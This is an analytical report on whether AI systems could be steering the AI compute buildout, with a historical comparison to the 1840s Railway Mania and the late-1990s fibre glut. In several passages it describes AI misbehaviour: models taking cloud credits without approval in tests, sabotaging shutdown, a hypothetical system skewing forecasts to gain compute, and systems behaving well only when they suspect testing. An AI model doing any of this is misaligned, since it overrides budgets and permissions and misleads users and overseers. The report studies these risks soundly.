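# Would a compute buildout driven by AI influence look different from an ordinary bubble?

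## The question, and what would count as an answer

Training and running artificial intelligence (AI) takes computing power, or compute, which requires specialised chips, data centres to house them and electricity to run both. The compute buildout is the construction of all this. Most of its cost is capital expenditure (capex), the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up the latest forecasts from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft and got a total of $720 billion to $740 billion of capex for 2026, some of it for purposes other than AI.

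Investors once had to ask whether spending on railways and fibre-optic cable was wise, and the same question applies to AI compute. Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems trained on text that answer questions and can act as agents. Unlike railways or cables, they also advise people on investments and write forecasts and reports that other people read. If their output favours AI, part of the buildout may exist because of it. The question here is whether an outside observer could detect this.

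### Builders, bubbles and overbuilding

Most companies that use AI don't build the computing capacity themselves. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compared capex with revenue at large American companies from 2016 to 2025, and suggests that most of them buy AI through cloud services, so adopting it barely affects their own capital spending. Hyperscalers and neoclouds do most of the building. Hyperscalers are the few very large cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. Neoclouds are newer companies that rent out AI chips and usually pay for them with debt. In Harvard Gazette's *Should U.S. be worried about AI bubble?*, Andy Wu of Harvard Business School explains that neoclouds have borrowed heavily against still-hypothetical cash flows, building data centres now and expecting somebody else to pay for them later.

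An asset's fundamental value is what it is worth given the income one can expect it to produce. A bubble is a rise of prices well above fundamental value, sustained by the expectation of further rises. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, follow a standard economic model and split the price of an asset into two parts:

*P* = *F* + *B*

Here *F* is the fundamental part and *B* is the bubble. In the simplest version of the model, *B* has to grow at the rate of return investors require for as long as the bubble lasts, since otherwise nobody would want to hold it. Nobody observes *F*, so an analyst has to estimate it from guesses about future profit margins, market shares and the working life of chips. A small change in any of these guesses can make an expensive share look cheap.

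Wu uses "bubble" more loosely, to mean a large gap between the value people imagine a technology creating and the money anyone has made from it so far. By that standard, a technology that later earns its investors large returns may well have been a bubble in its early years. The price-based definition is stricter and easier to distinguish from overbuilding.

Overbuilding means building more physical capacity than later demand can pay for, whether or not there is a bubble in prices. In Wang and Chen's test for this, each year's AI revenue has to cover the capex divided by the equipment's useful life, plus running costs and a return on the capital tied up. If a company buys $60 billion of servers and they last six years, the life Alphabet generally assumes for its own, they must bring in $10 billion a year to cover the purchase price, before electricity and interest. If better chips make them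 obsolete after three years, the figure is $20 billion. The result of the test can therefore depend on an assumption about future chips.

Companies can also overbuild knowingly, even when their shares are correctly priced. Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* argues that a company alone in AI would build slowly, because designs keep changing and early data centres go out of date. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft each have to match the others or risk losing their cloud business, and a company rich enough to survive large write-offs may rationally build too much to keep its market position.

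### What AI steering means

AI steering is investment that differs from what it would have been if AI systems' advice, writing or actions had been neutral about AI. For example, a board might ask an LLM how fast demand for rented chips will grow, get a higher answer than a neutral one, and approve two data halls instead of one because of it. The second hall would be the result of steering. If the board had wanted two halls all along and only used the answer to support the proposal, the advice would still be biased, but it wouldn't have steered the investment.

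A neutral system treats an AI project as it would any other project with the same prospects, so it may well recommend building the data centre. The comparison is with a world in which AI systems are just as capable but have no lean towards AI projects. A world without AI would have no AI data centres, so comparing with it would not show the effect of the lean.

Researchers can make this comparison directly for a model's answers. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models to estimate salaries and changed only the job title, from a non-AI title to a closely matched AI one. The predicted salary rose by about 10 per cent. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, had a user mention a possible investment in a named AI company and then ask how likely the AI bubble was to pop within five years. The company's name should not affect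 the answer, but Claude models, which Anthropic makes, gave lower odds of a burst when the company was Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such bias towards OpenAI, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. Part of the shift may come from misreading, since models sometimes took the question to be about the company itself. Any bias here is also towards one firm rather than AI in general.

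Betley and colleagues could ask the same question many times with one word changed, but nobody can rerun 2026 with neutral models and count the data centres. This report's question is hard mainly because anyone estimating steering has to reconstruct that missing comparison from indirect evidence.

People who invest in AI because it is useful are not being steered by it, even when AI is clearly a cause of its own growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models one such loop, in which more capable AI raises economic output, the extra output pays for more compute, and the compute makes AI more capable. This loop would work even if all AI advice were neutral. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), an essay on how people might gradually lose influence as AI spreads, describes another cycle that requires no bias in what AI systems write. In this cycle, investors favour AI-driven businesses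 because they scale more cheaply than businesses that depend on human labour. The expectation of capable AI also reduces investment in people's skills, which makes the shift to AI more likely.

This distinction makes much otherwise suggestive data hard to use. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) reports that firms one standard deviation more exposed to AI had capex about 9.6 per cent higher, for a given level of spending the year before. The correlation would look much the same whether those firms were building because AI pays, because their managers were excited about it, or because they had taken slanted advice.

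The definition covers both accidental and goal-directed steering. Steering is accidental when it comes from bias, flattery or shared errors, and goal-directed when it comes from a system that pursues more compute. The definition also covers steering in either direction. Models whose assessments of AI were too pessimistic would hold spending below its neutral level, although the concern here is with steering that raises it.

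### Steered or overbuilt: two separate questions

Steering is about what caused the spending, and overbuilding is about whether later demand will pay for it. Answering one question does not answer the other, so there are four combinations. Wang and Chen's comparison of past technology booms supplies real examples of the two without steering, but the examples of the two with steering are invented.

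| | Later demand pays for the capacity | Later demand does not pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI steering** | Cloud computing, whose builders went on to earn durable cash flows | Telecom fibre around 2000, which left debt and idle capacity |
| **AI steering** | Slanted forecasts persuade a company to add a second data hall, and customers fill it | Slanted forecasts persuade a company to add a second data hall, and it stands half empty |

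Wu's view makes the bottom left case plausible. Wu thinks the industry is, if anything, building too slowly for the long-run need, above all on the electrical grid. If that is right, and if human investors left to themselves would be too cautious, biased advice could push spending towards the right level by accident, though the advice would still be steering it.

So neither a crash nor full data centres would show whether AI systems had pushed spending up. Even whether too much was built depends on when one looks. Wang and Chen note that the surplus fibre eventually proved useful, and that the builders' mistakes were often in timing and financing.

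### Three accounts of the same spending

One account is that the buildout is a human speculative boom, in which excitement, rivalry and easy credit push spending past what demand will support, much as they have before. On this account, people are excited about AI, but the output of AI systems does not contribute to their excitement. The race that Sequoia Capital describes also fits this account, although its participants may be thinking quite soberly.

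A second account is that the buildout is a sound response to demand, because customers want more compute than exists. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October, as Chittum reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026). Hood has an interest in saying this, but revenue at Azure, the company's cloud business, had also grown by 48 per cent. The customers who pay for the buildout may not be the ones investors expect. In *Maybe there is no AI bubble*, Kayser-Bril (2026) doubts that consumers will ever repay the investment and suspects that governments will, because generative AI suits surveillance. The capacity would then have paying customers, but "sound" would hardly describe that demand.

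The third account is that AI systems partly steer the buildout, so that some of the spending would have happened later or not at all if they had been neutral about AI.

These accounts can all be true at once, in different proportions. Wang and Chen examine the industry layer by layer, from chips to applications, and conclude that AI is "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". A chip maker with customers waiting and a speculative data centre with no tenant can belong to the same boom. More than one account can even apply to a single order. Suppose LLMs persuade thousands of companies to buy AI services they would not have bought on neutral advice. A hyperscaler that builds to meet those orders is responding soundly to real demand from paying customers, but AI influence has still steered the spending.

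So the useful quantity to estimate is the share of spending that would disappear if AI systems were neutral, which could be zero, a few per cent or much more. A yes or no answer to whether AI is steering the buildout would be of little use.

### Signs that separate the accounts, and signs that do not

An observation helps us choose between two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one than under the other. The likelihood ratio measures this difference by dividing the observation's probability under one hypothesis by its probability under the other. When the ratio is close to one, the observation gives little reason to change one's mind about which hypothesis is true, however striking it looks.

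Debt-financed construction, for example, would be expected in a speculative boom, a sound buildout, or one driven by AI influence. The companies that laid too much fibre had borrowed heavily. But a sound buildout can also need debt, because a data centre costs money today and earns it back over years. Even Amazon, with demand for its cloud services still high, now spends more on capex than its operations bring in. If slanted AI forecasts had made boards and lenders too hopeful, companies would borrow then too. The size and terms of the loans may help show whether the boom is speculative, but they are almost no evidence about whether AI is steering it. Debt matters for a different reason. According to Wu, borrowing is what separates a hype cycle that fades quietly from a bubble that does real damage when it ends.

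Soaring share prices have a similar weakness. Statistical tests can identify periods of explosive price growth, but Wang and Chen point out that a young technology's fundamentals may be growing explosively too. The price curve would also look the same whether human investors had talked themselves into a bubble or LLMs had encouraged it.

A better sign would be one that depended only on how optimistic or pessimistic the models' answers about AI are. Suppose an update made one widely used LLM's answers about AI more pessimistic without making the LLM less useful. If the companies that relied on it then cut their building plans, while similar companies that used other models did not, only the third account would have predicted this.

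No published study seems to have looked for such an effect or otherwise directly tested whether AI systems have changed physical investment. In the closest work, Trabelsi and colleagues and Betley and colleagues measured what models answer, but a slanted answer can affect investment only if someone with a budget acts on it. Wang and Chen's framework for diagnosing an AI bubble covers exposure to AI, fundamentals, price movements, hype and whether capex can pay for itself. It includes measures of investor sentiment, but not of how far AI systems helped to form it.

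## Theory: how AI systems could push investment towards compute

A data centre gets built because someone signs an order, grants a loan or buys shares in the company that builds it. AI systems could change one of those decisions in at least six ways, and each should leave different evidence.

### From a model's output to money spent

AI systems could push investment towards compute most simply through biased advice. For example, a board might approve a second data hall because an LLM's demand forecast was too high. Such a forecast can raise a project's expected return above the company's required rate, so the pro-AI bias that experiments have measured matters only for projects near that threshold. This bias should lead companies that rely on models that produce higher demand forecasts to plan more construction than similar companies that rely on models that produce lower ones.

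AI models could increase investment in compute by flattering their users, even if the models have no view about AI. Suppose a finance chief is half convinced by a plan for a new data hall and describes it to a model that tends to agree with its users. The model praises the plan, and the chief becomes more confident and orders a bigger hall. The model would also agree with a sceptic, who would become more sceptical, so flattery raises total spending only if the people with budgets already favour AI. It should also widen the differences between companies, with enthusiasts building more than before and sceptics building less.

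AI-written analysis and news can reach people who never use a model. An analyst drafts a report with an LLM, a news site summarises it, and a lender reads the summary. The text may also end up in the training data of later models. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives an early example, "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and models from other companies later adopted the same persona after a few lines of prompting. A claim about future compute shortages could spread in the same way. Buyers who read that chips will run short may order early and cause the shortage. Sociologists call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, as when a bank fails because its customers believe it will. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) applies the idea to AI. Evidence of such spread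 would be the same claims and figures appearing in many places at about the same time, without one outlet having copied another.

People can also delegate the decision itself to an AI. A trading agent that buys shares in data-centre companies makes it easier for them to raise money, and a budgeting agent can move a department's funds into cloud services. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, argues that the effect on markets depends less on how intelligent the agents are than on how varied they are and how directly their decisions lead to action. When many decision-makers rely on the same few models, one error can move a lot of money at once. Gong expects "bounded autonomy" in the near term, with people supervising the agents, and this supervision would catch some of these errors. If delegation is affecting investment, funds or departments that use the same model should move money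 in the same direction within a short time.

Agents also use compute when they work, and some can order more of it. A coding agent might start extra copies of itself or rent a larger server. The cloud company sees higher revenue and builds more capacity to match. This is steering if the agent habitually picks the compute-heavy way of doing a job, such as fifty trial runs where five would do, but not if the extra work is worth its cost. Habitual overuse should raise compute per finished task without improving the results.

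Deliberate persuasion requires much more of the system, which would have to pursue compute as a goal, recognise which readers can affect the supply, and adjust its answers to them. For example, it might skew a forecast for an electricity planner but give an accurate answer to a student who asked the same question. The bias should be strongest where the answer can change how much compute gets built.

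### Where an accidental lean could come from

Trabelsi and colleagues suggest several possible origins for the pro-AI bias they measured. Public writing increasingly links AI with growth and innovation, so a model trained on it may learn to treat "AI" as a sign of promise. Developers then tune models on human ratings, which favour answers that seem helpful, ambitious or agreeable. They also usually tell the model it is an AI assistant, which may strengthen the bias. As models train on text that other models wrote, the views in that text may narrow towards those that were already dominant. Their experiments tested none of these explanations.

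Developers' commercial interests could also bias models towards enthusiasm about AI. A company that sells access to models earns more when its customers expect a lot from AI, and it needs investors who share that expectation. If it kept the model versions that led people to use its products most, it could end up with an enthusiastic tone that nobody had chosen. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on that essay, describes a more extreme hypothetical in which sellers compete with assistants that subtly flatter people into more use, and spend less and less on making them truthful.

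There is little evidence for a commercial source. Betley and colleagues found that only Anthropic's models favoured their own maker, which counts against the idea that every company's model promotes the company. The finding is only weak evidence on whether models promote a good opinion of AI in general, which is in every developer's interest. If a developer did train such a bias on purpose, the steering would still be accidental in the sense used here, because the aim would be the company's and not the system's.

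### Why a system might pursue compute

Goal-directed steering could occur even if nobody gave a system the aim of getting more compute. Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that this aim could follow from almost any other, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Things such as continued operation, information and resources help with a very wide range of goals, so a capable agent will probably seek them whatever it ultimately values. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists compute among these resources, alongside money and energy. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky gave the example of an agent that turns the whole planet into computing resources to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

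Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into a theorem. They modelled an agent's world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. They then defined the power an agent has in state *s*:

Power(*s*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

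*R*(*s*) is the reward in the current state, and *V*(*s*) is the total reward the agent can collect from that state onwards if it acts optimally. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1. The average is over many possible sets of rewards, so power measures how well the agent could do across many different goals. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a shutdown state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3.

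The theorem is about which actions are optimal. For example, an agent might have to settle in one of three places, which are switched off, in room A or in room B. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these places. "Off" gets the highest reward in two of them, and in the other four the agent does best by staying on. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the options one action opens up contain a copy of the options another action opens up, the first action is optimal for at least as many shuffles of the rewards as the second. Since shutdown usually leaves an agent with one option, avoiding it is optimal for "most" rewards in this sense.

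The proof assumes that the world is finite and that the agent can observe all of it and always acts optimally. It also gives equal weight to every shuffle of the rewards, although developers choose rewards with care. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits and expect the main conclusions to hold more widely. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the requirement of optimal behaviour and covers many kinds of decision-maker whose choices one can redirect by changing a setting. But the original theorem is about keeping options open. At the end of the original paper, Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would also gather resources at others' expense, which is the part that matters for compute.

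### What the philosophers dispute

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent may not pursue something even if it would be useful for the agent's goals. Money helps with nearly everything people want, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Anyone arguing that AI systems would cause a catastrophe must also show that they would pursue power so hard that humanity would permanently lose control.

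AI systems could steer investment towards compute without pursuing it to a catastrophic degree. A system that biased its demand forecasts upwards by a few per cent would be pursuing compute only mildly, and Thorstad's doubts about catastrophe would not rule that out. But even if more compute would help a model with almost any task, the model won't necessarily try to get it.

Thorstad also objects to the theorem's method of counting states. Suppose a designer replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it only counts sheep. With ten such states and the two rooms, the highest reward falls on a sheep-counting state in five out of six shuffles, so "most" agents would now choose the sheep-counting network. Either developers have an easy way to make agents safe, or a sophisticated agent would see that the ten states are practically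 the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour. Besides, an agent acts on the values it has, so its behaviour under shuffled values is weak evidence of what it will do.

Tarsney, responding to an earlier version of this criticism, defends a weaker claim that doesn't need the theorem's special assumptions about rewards. On Tarsney's account, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, and an agent with unknown goals will tend to prefer the wider range. But many real choices cannot be ranked this way. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable wants protection from the few bad ones, while an agent that finds most outcomes poor wants a better chance at the few good ones. Tarsney concludes that convergence predicts most about an agent with a real chance of near-total power, and may predict rather little in a world of many competing powers,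 where seeking more is risky. The market for compute in 2026 fits the second case fairly well, so the theory is a reason to check for compute-seeking but hardly to presume it.

Training might also accidentally teach a system to value compute for its own sake. One simple agent, trained to open chests with keys, began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Similarly, a model that did better in training whenever it had more compute might learn to seek compute. Thorstad replies that such examples involve very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions too well to make this kind of mistake. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise a bad plan when someone describes it, but not that it will avoid one while working on a task.

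### Do current models seek resources?

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven ordinary office tasks in simulated computer systems. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, and in most versions of the test the shortcut broke the rules. Two tasks were directly about compute. In one, the model had to submit a training job for AI chips before a deadline and could use an account with more privileges than its own to do so. In the other, a cloud budget was running short and the model could take credits from another team without approval.

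The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent). Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took one. Most cases came from three jobs, which included the budget job but not the chip job. Although newer models may behave differently, a general tendency to seek compute should have shown up more evenly across models and in both compute jobs.

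Whether the shortcut helped with the assigned work mattered most. When the official procedure could not succeed, the number of shortcuts rose from 4 to 37 in 210 runs. Models took an allowed shortcut 7.6 percentage points less often when it was useless than when it was useful. Telling the model that success was critical made no difference. In one case, the official options left the budget 500 credits short, and the Chinese model GLM-5.1 took the missing credits from another team. GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. Ignorance of the rules does not seem to explain most of the violations. In 69 of the 83 cases that a closer review confirmed, the model had opened the relevant policy or a similar document before it acted.

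Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent strategic planning against users. The models seem to have grabbed resources to finish a task, and this habit could raise compute use even without a lasting aim.

Some tests from 2025 produced more alarming results, but they are harder to interpret. In one, models often sabotaged their own shutdown while solving simple maths problems, though a follow-up traced much of this to ambiguous instructions. Other tests showed that models could acquire resources and deploy compute when researchers prompted or equipped them to, but not whether they would choose to. The tasks in *Instrumental Choices* were short and involved no real people, so they could not test whether a model would try to persuade someone to build a data centre. Deliberate persuasion by AI systems to gain compute remains a theoretical possibility.

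### Drift that no system intends

An economy could also turn towards compute without any bias or hidden goal in its AI systems, as Jan Kulveit and co-authors argue in *Gradual Disempowerment*. In their view, economies serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking or boycotting, and partly because economies cannot run without people. About 60 per cent of US GDP goes to pay for labour and about 70 per cent is consumer spending, so companies must pay workers and offer what consumers want.

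If AI did most work better and more cheaply than people, companies that insisted on human oversight would lose business to those that did not. Wages would shrink as a share of income, household spending would shrink with them, and more of the demand would come from businesses run by AI systems. Those businesses would spend more on chips and electricity than on food or housing. Their wealth would also give them influence over politics and culture, making the trend harder to stop. GDP might keep growing and people might live comfortably, even as almost all economic activity went into AI operations such as "building vast computing infrastructure".

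Most of this would explain heavy spending on compute without AI steering, and it applies mainly to a future in which people no longer do most of the work. The essay offers an argument and a few historical parallels but does not measure how far the process has gone.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people would still own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, who can use AI to invest it for them. The result might be extreme inequality, but some people would still decide what the economy was for. The notes rate the loss of all human control, even though AI does what its makers intend, as roughly ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI that doesn't do what its makers intend. *Gradual Disempowerment* partly anticipates this objection by describing a stage at which people live well from capital income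 while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. How serious that stage is depends on whether owners who disliked a decision could still reverse it.

Jedlička makes a different complaint, that the essay includes only feedback that speeds the process up. People have interpreted new technologies, argued about them and organised against them, and this has often changed the outcome. A town that refuses a data centre, or voters who blame one for their electricity bills, would slow the process. If such resistance is strong, the drift could stall or reverse long before compute dominates the economy.

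### How accidental and goal-directed steering would differ

An accidental bias comes from particular training text and tuning, so it should change when they change. A goal should affect the system's behavior across many settings, because the system would pursue it by whatever means were available.

| What changes | If the lean is accidental | If the system pursues compute |
|---|---|---|
| Developers release a version with different training | The lean grows, shrinks or reverses | The lean persists unless the new training removed the goal |
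| A user rewords the question | The lean may change noticeably | The lean stays much the same |
| The answer can no longer affect the supply of compute | The lean stays the same | The lean weakens or disappears |
| One way of getting compute stops working | Nothing else happens | The system tries another way |

Comparing versions is the easiest of these tests to run, but the result could mislead. All eleven models that Trabelsi and colleagues tested leaned towards AI in their salary estimates, though some leaned about four times as much as others. If developers keep using similar training text and tuning, an accidental bias could survive many updates and look like a goal. Retraining could also remove a real goal, making it look like an accidental bias.

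Researchers could better distinguish a bias learned from training text from a pursuit of compute by changing what is at stake in a forecast. A researcher could give a model the same facts and ask for the same demand forecast twice, once for a company about to order chips and once for a history lesson. A bias from training text should raise both forecasts by about the same amount, while a system pursuing compute would have a reason to raise only the company's. Flattery could also raise only the company's forecast if the company seemed to hope for a high number, so the researcher would also need to run the test with a company that seemed to hope for a low one.

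A system with a goal might also behave well whenever it suspected it was being tested. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of this suspicion in only 11 of their 1,680 runs, but they could not detect suspicions that a model left unstated. A neutral answer in a test is therefore better evidence against an accidental bias than against a goal.

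## The historical record: what infrastructure manias looked like without AI

Investors have overbuilt infrastructure several times without AI influence, and the features those episodes share show what an ordinary boom looks like. The two with enough records for a fairly full picture are the British Railway Mania of the 1840s and the American fibre-optic buildout of 1996 to 2001.

### The Railway Mania

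Railways solved a real problem in early nineteenth-century Britain, where the price of coal could double within a dozen miles of the mine, even where the roads were good. A first wave of railway speculation in the 1830s ended in a crash, but within a few years many of its lines were earning decent returns. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, a study of the 1840s boom, argues that investors learned the wrong lesson from this recovery. When share prices fell again, they blamed a temporary shortage of cash and expected prices to recover once construction stopped.

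The new boom began in late 1843. Good harvests had revived the economy, interest rates were falling and the existing railways were raising their dividends. Foreign ventures and new banks, meanwhile, had recently ruined many of their investors. Parliament had to approve every new line, and the mileage it approved rose from 91 in 1843 to 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Britain had only about 2,000 miles of railway when the boom began. Spending on construction peaked in 1847 at £43.9 million, or 7.3 per cent of GDP, more than twice Britain's military spending.

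Nearly all of this money came from private individuals. A subscriber to a new company paid a deposit of 10 per cent and promised to pay the rest when the company called for it. Campbell (2013), in *Deriving the railway mania*, argues that these partly paid shares amplified the boom because they worked like borrowing. Suppose a share cost £20 in full and its owner had paid £2. If the full value rose to £22, the £2 stake would be worth £4, and if it fell to £18, the stake would be worth nothing. Small deposits also let many companies raise money at the same time. Calls for the other 90 per cent came later and pushed share prices down.

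Critics were numerous and loud. *The Times*, by far the most influential newspaper, asked in July 1845 where the money for construction would come from. Most critics worried only about whether the country could afford to build the lines, and believed the lines would be profitable once they opened. Supporters replied that Britain had found even larger sums to fight Napoleon when it was poorer. A better objection was that there might not be enough passengers and freight. Sceptics had raised it in the 1830s, but it had almost vanished from public debate by 1845. By the time the writer Dionysius Lardner published a survey in October 1846 that made the problem plain, Parliament had already approved most of the mileage. The critics had also lost credibility by warning too early, because most of the disasters they predicted in 1844 had not happened a year later.

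Railway share prices peaked in the summer of 1845 and fell by 64 per cent over the next four years. A poor harvest and higher interest rates ended the wildest speculation by the end of 1845, but construction spending more than tripled between 1845 and 1847, while share prices were falling. Even in 1850, with shareholders in despair, the companies spent as much as they had in 1845. They had already sunk so much into unfinished lines that completing them for a small return seemed better than getting nothing.

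According to Odlyzko, construction cost about 50 per cent more than planned, revenues were 30 to 40 per cent below forecast, and running costs took half of revenue instead of the expected 40 per cent. Even the official projections showed a profit of only about 7 per cent of capital. For a line planned to cost £100, that meant expected revenue of about £11.70 a year, £7 of it profit. If revenue was 35 per cent lower and half of it went on running costs, the profit was about £3.80 on an actual cost of £150, a return of 2.5 per cent, when government bonds paid about 3 per cent.

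The railways themselves were useful. By 1852 the companies had built about 60 per cent of the mileage Parliament approved during the boom, and by the early 1920s the network had grown to about 24,000 miles, roughly what enthusiasts had expected by 1850. In 1905 its revenue was 6 per cent of GDP. Many people thought its competing lines made it wasteful, but Odlyzko (2016) thinks central planning in the 1840s would probably have produced a worse network.

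### Were the railway investors naive?

Odlyzko calls the British railway mania a "collective hallucination", based on simple arithmetic. British railways took in about £6 million in 1845. To earn the returns they hoped for on all the planned lines, investors needed revenue of about £60 million a year by around 1850, which was over 10 per cent of GDP and as much as the government collected in taxes. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million. Newspaper readers could have spotted the problem by multiplying published figures, but Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters all bought railway shares. One weakness of the argument is that Odlyzko infers the £60 million from the size of the planned network and the profits investors expected, rather than taking it from investors' own statements.

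Merchants, gentlemen, officers and nobles supplied most of the capital in the British railway mania of the 1840s, although a popular account blames widows, clergymen and clerks who knew nothing about business. Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, examined two lists of subscribers that Parliament printed in 1845 and 1846. Merchants supplied 30.7 per cent of the capital, and gentlemen, officers and nobles another 34.3 per cent. Clergymen and women supplied just 1.2 per cent. The top 4 per cent of investors supplied half of the total. Many subscribers had also owned shares before. At least 30.6 per cent of the Scottish railway subscribers also appeared on a list of shareholders in Scottish banks.

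Members of the committees that promoted new lines put up 18.5 per cent of the capital for their own schemes, and the lines they invested in did worse than average in the long run, so insiders did not simply trick everyone else. Directors of established railways chose somewhat better investments.

These lists probably understate the role of small investors. The 1846 list includes only people who subscribed at least £2,000, and neither list shows who bought shares from the original subscribers. Shareholder records from one established company, the Great Western Railway, show that more people bought late and lost money than sold in time and made money. Women and inexperienced investors were more likely to be among those who lost.

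Campbell and Turner's figures contradict Odlyzko's description of most investors as new to share markets, at least for the people who supplied most of the money. The figures weaken his main argument less, because his best examples of deluded investors are wealthy, educated and well connected. Experience in trade helped people choose between lines, but it did not lead them to ask whether the country could support all of them. *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (Campbell, 2012) takes a position in between. It argues that investors acted sensibly on their expectations and forecast short-term dividends well, but could not forecast further ahead.

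So it would not be surprising if experienced people led the AI boom and still turned out to be wrong. Many capable investors might make the same mistake even without AI advice.

### The fibre buildout

The internet became a mass-market service in the mid-1990s, after web browsers made it easy to use and providers began charging a flat fee. Traffic on the American backbone, the long-distance links that join smaller networks, grew about a hundredfold during 1995 and 1996. Meanwhile, deregulation let new companies dig up the streets and compete with the old telephone monopolies. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) argues that the telecom boom makes sense only in light of these technological and regulatory changes, which made the industry's future very hard to forecast.

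New carriers raised money easily, selling shares and borrowing heavily, and Wall Street banks earned large fees for helping them. More than a dozen companies built expensive networks, each hoping to win the same customers. The total length of long-distance fibre grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, according to Odlyzko's slides on the crash.

As with the railways, there were public warnings. In late 2000, the *Wall Street Journal* ran two stories about a fibre glut, pointing out that builders had borrowed to create capacity and now had to find buyers for it. Brown's trade magazine article *WSJ fiber stories off the mark* dismissed the newspaper's reasoning as superficial.

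*Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) attributes the crash of 2000 to investors realising that the capacity in place and under construction greatly exceeded the traffic. Construction stopped much sooner than it had in the railway mania of the 1840s. American businesses' spending on communications equipment rose 28.6 per cent in 2000 and fell 21.1 per cent in 2001.

*Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (*The Seattle Times*, 2002) reports that about 95 per cent of the fiber-optic cable lay unused by January 2002. *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* (Dreazen, *Wall Street Journal*) puts the share in use at only 2.7 per cent. Both figures somewhat overstate the waste, because digging is expensive and builders sensibly lay spare strands while the trench is open. But the price of bandwidth fell by an average of 65 per cent a year for two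 years, and most of the long-haul data carriers filed for bankruptcy protection. Level 3 Communications survived, but its shares lost more than 95 per cent of their value.

Other companies then got the networks cheaply. Carriers that came out of bankruptcy without their debts could undercut rivals that still had theirs. The reference site Caslon reports an OECD estimate that American companies sold over $30 billion of international telecom infrastructure to foreign buyers for $4 billion. Odlyzko's slides show that total revenue from telecom services kept rising while the equipment suppliers collapsed.

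Not all the spending of the late 1990s was a mistake. Doms (2004), in *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*, compared what American businesses spent on computers, software and communications equipment with the predictions of a model that the Federal Reserve uses. The model works out how much equipment companies should want from the cost of using it for a year:

Cost of use = *p* × (*i* + *δ* − *π*)

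Here *p* is the purchase price, *i* the interest rate, *δ* the rate at which the equipment wears out and *π* the yearly change in its price. For technology this cost fell by 6 to 7 per cent a year in the 1990s, mainly because purchase prices kept dropping, so companies had good reason to buy more. The model explains most of the growth in investment up to 1998. For 1999 it predicted growth of 14.7 per cent, but investment grew by 20.5 per cent. Doms traces much of this excess to telecom carriers and internet start-ups.

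One could do the same for AI chips to help separate the spending that cheaper computing explains from the rest. But the rest would include any excess optimism, whether from people or AI systems.

### How one false number spread

For several years, people in the industry repeated that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The claim came from UUNet, a subsidiary of the phone company WorldCom that ran one of the largest backbones. In 1997 the software company Inktomi published a white paper quoting this estimate from UUNet's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell. The US Department of Commerce repeated it in April 1998, citing Inktomi's paper. Odlyzko (2010) traces the claim through these sources in *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list of network engineers.

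Analysts, journalists and the telecom regulator also repeated the figure. Dreazen found that WorldCom was the only source for it in both the Commerce Department's reports and the regulator's. Someone who saw the claim in a government report, an analyst's note and a newspaper could easily have mistaken these for three independent confirmations.

Executives then used the claim to justify building. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* recounts that in late 2000 James Crowe, the head of Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months. Crowe presented this as proof that the supply of fibre could not meet demand within the next few years. UUNet's chief operating officer was still telling the *Washington Post* in September 2000 that internet use had doubled every three months for five years.

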